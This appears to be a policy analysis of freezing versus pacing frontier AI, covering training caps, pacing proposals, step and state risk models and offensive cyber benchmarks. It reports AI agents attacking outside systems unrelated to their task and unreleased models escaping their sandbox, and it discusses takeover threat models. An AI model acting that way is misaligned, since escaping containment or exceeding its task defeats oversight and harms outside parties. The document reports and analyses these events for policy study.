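# Would freezing AI at its current capabilities be safer than continuing to scale it?

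## What a freeze would stop and who proposes it

A freeze on artificial intelligence (AI) is a policy that stops the most capable AI models from becoming more capable while people keep using existing models. The alternative is continued scaling, in which developers keep building stronger models with more computing power, better methods and, increasingly, help from AI itself. The choice became an active political issue in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. That autumn, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, published their own proposals. Neither man wants a full stop. Other people do, but they disagree about what it should cover.

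### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, a program adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text and other data. In post-training, developers adjust them further by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference and doesn't change the parameters. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that computer chips perform.

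The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given time, including unreleased ones, because companies use new models in-house before customers see them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Two signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employees' statement, describe other abilities in their comments. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI credits current systems with superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics. Dawn Song of Meta reports that agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. Agents have also done this without being asked, as when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems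 unrelated to their task in the summer of 2026. The attack became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models).

### Four things a freeze could forbid

"Freeze" can name at least four different rules, and some of them would not hold the frontier still.

A training cap forbids training runs above a set size. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. A cap alone would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation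 needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the limit could reach a capability that takes 3^4, or 81, times as much computation today. Single inventions can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of the usual trend.

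A release ban forbids companies to offer stronger models to the public but doesn't restrict their internal research, so capabilities would keep advancing out of public view. The ban does keep new capabilities away from ordinary criminals for as long as the companies' security holds, which may not be long. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal a company's new algorithms even if the company had never deployed, or even built, a dangerous model with them.

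A research ban targets the search for better methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on training techniques that raise general capability or make it much cheaper, on decentralised training that could escape monitoring, on the manufacture of AI chips, and on more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Without a cap, a company could still apply the methods it already knows with ten times the chips, so Scher and colleagues want both rules at once.

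The broadest freeze would ban all improvements, including better instructions to a model and better software around it. None of the leading proposals goes this far. Such a rule seems hard to enforce, because even a user who found a better way to phrase a request would be breaking it.

A training cap combined with a research ban, applied to both released and unreleased models, is therefore the closest thing to a true freeze. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simpler domestic version. Its first option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers.

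One assumption behind the MIRI design has become doubtful. Scher and colleagues leave people free to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warn that once models can do so, a halt has to control inference as well as training. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a freeze that began at the end of 2026 would need a rule about what existing models may work on, which a freeze in 2025 could have done without.

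### Hard cases

The four rules come apart when someone changes, surrounds, copies or releases a model that already exists.

| | Training cap | Release ban | Research ban | Standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an old model | Legal below the limit | Legal in-house; no release if the result is stronger | Legal with known methods | Illegal |
| Building better tools around it | Legal | Legal | Legal with known methods | Illegal |
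| Copying its abilities into a smaller model | Legal below the limit | Legal | Legal with known methods | Illegal if the copy beats others of its size |
| Releasing a stronger model that a company already holds | Legal | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |

Fine-tuning is hard to regulate because the same procedure can change a model's capabilities a little or a lot. A bank that tunes a two-year-old model to sort letters doesn't advance the frontier, but a developer that puts its best model through another long round of reinforcement learning may advance it with no new pre-training. Scher and colleagues would count any training of a model that predates their proposed agreement as post-training and limit it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. This would hardly affect small users, since a cluster of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, needs a week to reach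 even 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts.

A search engine, a memory, or a program that splits a job among many copies of a model can also make an AI system more capable without changing any of the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues exclude methods of this sort, such as prompting (writing better instructions), from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Yet in their notes on research, they list advances in inference algorithms among the things a ban would have to cover. They seem to distinguish using a model cleverly from studying how to get more out of models in general, but that distinction would quickly blur in practice. Most people would understand a freeze on the frontier to leave such tools alone, so frozen models could still become more useful, including to criminals.

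A freeze would do little to stop existing capabilities from spreading. One way they spread is distillation, in which engineers train a small model on a large model's answers to copy its abilities. The copy is usually weaker than the original, so distillation doesn't advance the frontier. But the copy runs on cheaper hardware, and its makers may have left out the safeguards.

A freeze would also leave released models in use. Withdrawing them would be a rollback, which is no longer possible for some models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They concede that an agreement could at most prevent large modifications.

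The table's last row concerns strong models that a laboratory has built but not released when a freeze begins. Releasing one would break neither a training cap nor a research ban, because the model already exists. But it would give the public, including criminals, access to a stronger model than they had before. A freeze meant to limit misuse would also need a rule on releasing such models.

### Pausing and pacing

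A temporary pause stops work for a short or fixed time, often at one company. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another escape in September led to the second pause. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), this pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the newest generation of models, while ChatGPT and the company's interface for outside developers kept running. That resembles a small-scale freeze, since existing products stayed in use while work on stronger models stopped. But it applied to only one company, and its competitors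 could still develop more capable models.

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, though people use the word more loosely in public debate. Lifland and colleagues define it as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created, and they include temporary pauses. Their other options are closer to a speed limit. One would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The last would cap risk at a level such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

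Pacing can also turn into a freeze that nobody chose. Westover describes schemes under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and must halt development if it can't. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Strict auditors would therefore stop all frontier development. But Westover expects that commercial pressure would instead keep dangerous work going, with the auditors' approval.

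### The rival options and the meaning of "safer"

A freeze has to be compared with two forms of scaling. Under full-speed scaling, every company trains its next model as soon as it has the chips, money and methods, and slows down only if it chooses to. Under paced scaling, the most advanced models keep improving, but companies or governments limit how fast. A freeze might well be safer than full-speed scaling but less safe than paced scaling, so evidence against full-speed scaling doesn't by itself show that a freeze is the safest option.

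Whether a freeze would be safer depends on which harms count. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, making biological weapons or deceiving the public on a large scale. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive other catastrophes, including war and engineered disease, but that an AI takeover would be irreversible. A freeze would block systems that do not exist yet, which are the main concern in most arguments about takeover, but it would leave in place every model that criminals can use today.

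The period over which safety is judged matters as much. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns that what he calls capability restraint could, among other drawbacks, create an overhang, in which unused progress builds up during a halt and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. A freeze could in that case make its own years safer and the years after them more dangerous, so counting only the frozen years would overstate its benefits.

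A freeze that makes one group safer can endanger another. Carlsmith worries mainly that international restraint would concentrate power and might unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt they propose would give up the American lead and forgo useful capabilities. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes about delay with the sick in mind. For a policy decision, the most sensible measure of safety is probably the chance of a global catastrophe, from misuse or loss of control, over a period that runs past the end of the freeze. Forgone cures are then a drawback of the policy to be weighed separately.

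### Who wants what

In March 2023, before today's models existed, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories kept training. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that matter now.

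The employees' statement of July 2026 is more modest than the 2023 letter and comes from people much closer to the work. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not commit to slowing down. Their comments show that people with quite different views signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supports the effort but cautions that it works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

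Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down, AI's acceleration of AI research and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on using AI to build its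 successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has on its own paused model launches, delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and promised as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is also a form of pacing, since they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin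 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a threshold with a safeguard test could constrain companies, but the plan doesn't constrain any company yet because it has no numerical limit or enforcer.

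Critics who want a stop think these measures would slow AI far too little. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. The AI Futures Project has a more conditional plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China appears set on racing, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which is longer than the American lead over China,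 and that a domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough.

MIRI's halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under demanding conditions, which might include strong controls on misuse and years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). For new models, their cap is stricter than a freeze because it is below the size of the largest past training runs, but existing models would stay in use.

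Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, makes the plainest call for a freeze. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks everyone who builds frontier AI to stop, and to work instead on specialised systems and on spreading the general models that already exist. Like Scher and colleagues, he argues chiefly from loss of control, though they mention protection against the misuse of more powerful AI as a further benefit of a halt. Neither proposal depends on the claim that today's models are safe in the hands of criminals, and Ralston's would give more people access to those models.

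## The risk of standing still and the risk of advancing

A freeze would avoid the danger of introducing stronger models, but it would prolong exposure to the danger from existing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the usual names for these dangers, step risk and state risk, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Delay affects them differently because step risk comes from making a transition, while state risk accumulates the longer a situation lasts.

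State risk comes from being in a given situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives asteroids as an example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

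The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of step risk. That description fits the fear that a newly built system will seize control. It also fits OpenAI's two sandbox escapes of 2026, which happened while the company was still finding out what its new models would do. But misuse is a state risk, because every month in which criminals can use a model that helps them break into computers is another month in which they may succeed. Loss of control can be a state risk too. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan counts part of it as state risk because a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions on any day it is in use.

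### Adding up risk over time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time into a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of getting through the whole period is

S = e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is a little below 12% because each later month adds risk only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference is negligible for small risks but significant for large ones. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

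Gan writes H, the total risk over a period of development, as the sum of state risk and step risk. State risk is the hazard at each level of capability multiplied by the time spent there. Step risk is the danger of each advance, which in Gan's model depends only on how far the frontier moves. Slower development therefore increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, if nothing else changes. During a complete pause, step risk stops growing while state risk keeps accumulating.

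A temporary freeze postpones step risk without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's models carry a hazard of 1% a year and that the next big advance carries a cumulative hazard of 0.10. Advancing at once gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. Freezing for three years and then making the same advance raises the cumulative hazard to 0.13 and the chance of catastrophe to about 12%. So a freeze that only delays the advance increases the total risk. A freeze can help only if people use the time to make the advance safer, if the danger from existing models falls enough in the meantime to change what follows, or if the advance never comes.

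Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small chance of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. The operation is dangerous for a few hours but may cure the patient, though a better surgeon might be available next year. Bostrom uses this comparison to correct people who liken AI development to Russian roulette, where declining to play carries no risk. How well the comparison fits depends on how ill the patient is and whether the operation would be a cure.

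### Why faster progress can mean less risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the best-known formal argument against standing still. The argument concerns technology as a whole, not AI in particular. Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the simplest model, a single number A represents the level of technology and rises without limit. The hazard rate h(A) depends only on that level and is always above zero. It may rise or fall as technology advances, since new technology includes both ways of engineering germs and ways of detecting them.

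Humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add it up over levels of technology instead of over years. If v(A) is the speed of progress at level A, the time spent on a small advance dA is dA/v(A), so

H = ∫ h(A_t) dt = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA.

Speed now appears only in the denominator, so faster progress lowers H. If a stretch of progress carries a hazard of 1% a year and takes ten years, it adds 0.10 to H, but at double speed it takes five years and adds 0.05. This holds even when the levels ahead are more dangerous than the present one, because people would have had to pass through those levels anyway and would now spend less time in them. But the hazard would also rise sooner, so people living through an acceleration might wrongly conclude that it had been a mistake.

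If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the total hazard over time, H, to be finite, long-term survival is possible and acceleration makes it more likely. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and a temporary acceleration would not prevent it, though a permanent one may make H finite.

If technology stops permanently at a level with annual hazard h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% for a millennium and almost none for ten millennia. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that retreating to a safer past would not help either. If the world were repeatedly returned to 1924, it would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

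This result is much weaker when a freeze is temporary. In the paper's main simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1% a year and civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.6 points, and a freeze that cut a later step risk by even one percentage point would roughly make up for that. But the argument depends far more on how large today's hazard is than on whether it is above zero. If it were 1% a year, a ten-year standstill would reduce the chance of survival, whatever it was, by almost a tenth of its value.

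Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to hope that the hazard will fall. As societies grow richer, they can afford to give up more consumption for safety, and they want to, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In their second model, a planner chooses what share x of possible consumption to allow, and the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society could always lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner cuts x and the hazard falls. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard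 begins to fall around the middle of this century. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer than it would under logarithmic utility.

A freeze on frontier AI would delay that safer future to the extent that economic growth depends on stronger models. It would not stop growth altogether, since companies would keep finding uses for the models they have.

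### Uneven progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge limits to the argument for speed. Their simple model gives no reason to think that technology is leading towards safety, so anyone who accelerates because of that model alone is acting on what they call a "blind hope". Their model with a planner does give a reason, but it assumes that the planner chooses well. They note that the researchers Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal even by conventional standards. They also say that none of this is a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main things growth is supposed to bring.

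The most important limit of this result for a freeze on AI is that it holds only when everything that affects the hazard accelerates equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x, where A is a technology that makes the world more dangerous and x is an index of protective tools and policies. The index improves over time as x = 1/(1 + t)^2, at a pace that A doesn't affect. If A grows as (1 + t)^k with k below 1, the hazard falls fast enough that H, its total over time, is finite. If k is above 1, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

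The paper doesn't calculate what happens when A stands still, but the calculation is easy. With k = 0, A stays at 1, H comes to 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%. With k = 0.5, H is 2 and the chance is about 14%. With k = 1.5, the chance is zero. In this example a freeze is permanently the safest policy, although the same paper proves that stagnation makes catastrophe certain. The two results are compatible because the proof stops everything that affects the hazard, while the example stops only the dangerous part.

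### Speed and the danger of each step

Step risk complicates the argument further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it as a yearly hazard proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. The exponent ζ (zeta) describes how the risk changes when several advances come at once. If ζ = 1, each advance has its own fixed risk, however many others are under way. Doubling the speed then doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk of a given stretch of progress stays the same. The economist Charles Jones used this assumption in two earlier models, one of which he called Russian roulette. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.

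If step risk is the only risk, stopping completely is always safest because it avoids all the later steps. This is the formal version of the case for a permanent freeze. It is compatible with the finding that speed makes no difference when ζ = 1, since moving more slowly through the same steps doesn't change the risk of each one.

Acceleration lowers risk in more cases when policy responds well. In the paper's model with a planner, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a limit that is always above 1. Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model understates the cost of safety when many experiments run at once. Testing a city's sewage for new germs costs the same however many laboratories the city has, but each laboratory needs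 its own protective equipment. Similarly, one reporting law can cover every AI developer, but researchers have to test each new model separately.

In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner shift the question from whether to accelerate to how fast to go. They object that earlier work treated stagnation as perfectly safe. Once some risky technology exists, they argue, the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their passage on step risk, the danger posed by experiments. If this danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments (ζ > 1), there can be a speed beyond which faster growth adds to the total risk, but that speed is never zero while existing technology carries some state risk.

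A small example shows where the optimum comes from. Let the state hazard be h a year and the step hazard c × v^2 a year, where v is the number of capability levels the frontier climbs in a year. Each level takes 1/v years, so the cumulative hazard per level is

h/v + c × v.

The first term rises as progress slows, and the second rises as it speeds up. Their sum is smallest at v = √(h/c), which is above zero whenever h is. If h = 0.01 and c = 0.04, the total risk per level is 0.05 at one level a year and falls to its minimum of 0.04 at half a level a year. At a tenth of a level a year it is 0.104, because people spend ten years at every level. With these made-up numbers, a moderate pace is safer than either full speed or a near-standstill.

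Step risk in AI may be of this kind. Companies in a hurry have less time to test each model before they start on the next, which suggests that ζ is above 1. Gan's model implicitly sets it at 1, but no one seems to have measured it. Even if the safest speed is slow, the conclusion that it can't be zero depends on the state hazard persisting while the frontier stands still.

### Can hazard fall during a freeze?

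Aschenbrenner stated that premise in an earlier essay, *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress. He wrote that if growth stopped in a time of high danger, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk". That is plausible for a halt to all technology, but a freeze on frontier AI is much narrower. Vaccine makers, software engineers and legislatures would keep working and could use existing AI models. Companies could keep fixing the security holes that today's models can find, though the models' ability to find new ones would not improve.

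*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a separate reason to go slowly, which is that it allows time for remedies. These include new laws and institutions, which are slow to set up, and technical remedies such as safety research and vaccines. Koh and Sanguanmoo sketch an extension of their model in which a dangerous technology can become safe at some rate, and wider use does not raise that rate. Under that assumption, remedies have the best chance of working if use is kept limited.

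If defences make the hazard fall fast enough, a freeze no longer leads to certain catastrophe. A hazard that starts at h and falls at a continuous rate d adds up to h/d over all future time. If it starts at 1% a year and falls at 10% a year, the total is 0.10, which means a 9.5% chance that catastrophe ever happens. But if the hazard shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, or levels off above zero, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. At a constant hazard h, for example, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), which goes to zero as T grows. Some danger from war or disease would surely remain, so the theorem about permanent stagnation probably still holds in a weak form, but it has little bearing on a freeze of five or ten years.

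It is harder to say whether the hazard would fall during a freeze. For it to fall, defences would have to improve faster than criminals learned to exploit existing models and copies of them spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that larger scale makes harms harder to undo, which may be wrong for AI in some fields. If the next model could design vaccines twice as fast, a freeze would slow the remedies as well as the threat. The question is whether the hazard falls faster with the frontier frozen or moving, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for computer security as for biology.

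A freeze also changes what people can learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, where people discover a technology's effects as time passes, from learning by doing, where they discover its effects by scaling it up. A freeze allows time for side effects that take years to appear however cautiously a company proceeds, but it prevents people from discovering those that appear only at a larger scale.

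Their main result favours a moving limit. They model a regulator and a company that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. No step the company takes can be reversed. The regulator works out the path it would choose with its own information and imposes it as a ceiling, which it raises only when new evidence allows. They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns, and that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. If the evidence is unfavourable, the ceiling can stay in place for a long time and amount to a freeze. But a freeze with an end date fixed in advance would ignore any evidence that arrived in the meantime.

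### How long to wait

If step risk falls with time and state risk accumulates, there should be a best moment to take the step. The simplest way to find it in the literature Bostrom surveyed is a model Binder published in 2021. Suppose the world faces a background hazard h until it takes a single dangerous step, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The step ends in catastrophe with probability P. If it goes well, the new system protects people against everything else, so the danger is over. Before the step, safety research shrinks P at a continuous rate r.

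To come through, humanity has to survive a wait of t years and then survive the step. The chance of both is

W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t)).

As the wait goes on, the first factor shrinks at the rate h. The second grows, because P falls by rP a year, and as a proportion of 1 − P this growth is rP/(1 − P). Waiting therefore pays for as long as

rP / (1 − P) > h.

According to Bostrom, the best time to advance is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. Gan applies this condition to a calibrated model of AI development in which no one knows how productive safety research is.

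If a step would carry a 20% risk today and safety research reduces that risk by 20% a year, the left side starts at 0.2 × 0.2/0.8, or 5% a year. If the background hazard is also 5%, waiting has no benefit. If the hazard is 1%, waiting is safer until P has fallen to about 4.8%, which takes 7.2 years. The table adds two cases in which the hazard changes during the wait. All its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

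| Background hazard | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year throughout | None | 80% |
| 1% a year throughout | 7.2 years | 89% |
| Starts at 1%, grows at 50% a year | 2.2 years | 84% |
| Starts at 1%, falls at 10% a year | 14 years | 92% |

Going at once would give an 80% chance of coming through in every row. The growing hazard is the most instructive case, because misjudging it can make waiting far worse than going at once. Someone who expected the hazard to stay at 1% and waited the full 7.2 years, while it actually grew by 50% a year, would have a 47% chance. A freeze could fail in this way if nobody had a means of noticing that the danger from existing models was rising.

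Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer freeze, but a freeze helps only if research moves fast enough. Suppose the freeze carries a constant hazard of 1% a year and advancing immediately carries a 20% risk. Waiting then lowers the total risk only if r, the rate at which research reduces the risk of advancing, is above 4% a year. If the freeze kept researchers from studying the systems they were trying to make safe, r could fall below that, and waiting would increase the total risk.

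A common shortcut is to favor delaying superintelligence as long as a year's delay lowers AI risk by more than it raises other risks, as McAleese (2022) proposes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. That reduction is far larger than the roughly 0.0001% annual risk McAleese assigns to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so the rule favors delay unless other risks reach about 1% a year. Binder's condition corrects that threshold to 2%, because half of the futures lost to some other disaster during the wait would have been lost to the AI anyway.

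McAleese also wrote that AI systems at the time were too weak to be a major source of existential risk, so the background hazard in that calculation came from everything except AI. If a freeze began now, some of that hazard would come from the frozen models.

### What the step leaves behind

Binder's model assumes that all danger ends after a successful step, which fits superintelligence better than it fits the next AI model on a company's schedule. After an ordinary release, some danger remains. It may be lower than before if the new AI model helps defenders more, or higher if it helps attackers more.

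The condition is easy to adapt. Call the hazard before the step h₀ and the hazard after it h₁, and count safety up to some fixed date beyond the step. Each year of waiting then replaces a year at h₁ with a year at h₀, so waiting pays while

rP / (1 − P) > h₀ − h₁.

Only the amount by which the step would reduce the hazard counts in favor of taking it. If the step would halve a hazard of 1%, the best wait in the worked example increases from 7.2 years to about 10.5. If it would leave the hazard unchanged, waiting is worthwhile for as long as safety research makes any progress. If stronger models would raise the hazard, the right side is negative, and waiting is worthwhile even if the step itself were perfectly safe.

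The dangers of today's models are a reason against a freeze only if the next models would reduce them. For misuse, that depends on whether stronger AI favours attack or defence in each field.

### Harms that can't simply be added together

All these models concern an event that can happen only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count extinction and its equivalents, and Gan counts an irreversible loss of human control. Most misuse can happen repeatedly. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent or an engineered epidemic that killed millions would be terrible, but people would recover and could suffer another one later. The natural measure for such events is how many to expect and how bad each would be. Adding their yearly chance to the chance of extinction gives a total that isn't the probability of any particular event.

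Adding the risk of recoverable disasters to the risk of unrecoverable ones can reverse the advice. Suppose that, during a freeze, the chance of a recoverable disaster is 5% a year and the chance of an unrecoverable one is 0.1%. Someone who put the sum into Binder's condition, with the same step risk as before, would get a background hazard of 5.1% and conclude that the world should take the step at once. That means accepting a 20% chance of extinction to avoid disasters that humanity would survive. With only the unrecoverable hazard in the formula, the best wait is about 18 years and humanity's chance of survival is 98%. One should expect about one recoverable disaster during that wait, a serious harm that the comparison should count separately.

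Comparing recoverable disasters with extinction requires a moral judgement about how many such disasters would be as bad as one extinction. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also counts all the future generations who might live. From the person-affecting perspective, an epidemic that killed one person in a hundred would be about a hundredth as bad as extinction. A 5% yearly chance of such an epidemic would then count as much as an extra 0.05% a year of extinction risk, and would shorten the best wait in the example by about two years. From the impersonal perspective, the epidemic would count for far less relative to extinction, because future generations could still live.

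Recoverable disasters can also make unrecoverable ones more likely. An epidemic or a collapse of power grids might start a war, or scatter the people who know how to make AI safe. The hazard rate should include this risk, which is the probability of the recoverable disaster multiplied by the chance that it leads to an unrecoverable one. If one in fifty of the disasters in the example led to an unrecoverable one, they would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the unrecoverable hazard, doubling it and cutting the best wait to about 15 years.

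## How capabilities grow and spread after the frontier stops

The risk of misuse during a freeze depends partly on how many people have existing models and how well they use them, and both can keep increasing for years.

### What a fixed model can still gain

Further post-training can bring the largest gains. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. About two months later it released a successor built on the same pre-trained network. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the new model, every gain came from post-training, and skill at attacking software developed faster than Z.ai had expected. The new model scored 54.4%, up from 24.4%, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Neither a training cap nor a research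 ban would necessarily prevent work like this.

Models also complete more tasks when they get more computing time for each one. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 when it had two hours for each and 130 when it had six. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 36 to 70. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which at first succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. Researchers then reran its failures with an allowance of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Rerunning only the failures overstates the gain, since a second attempt would succeed on some of them whatever the allowance. Cheaper computing would let ordinary criminals afford runs that only rich ones can pay for now.

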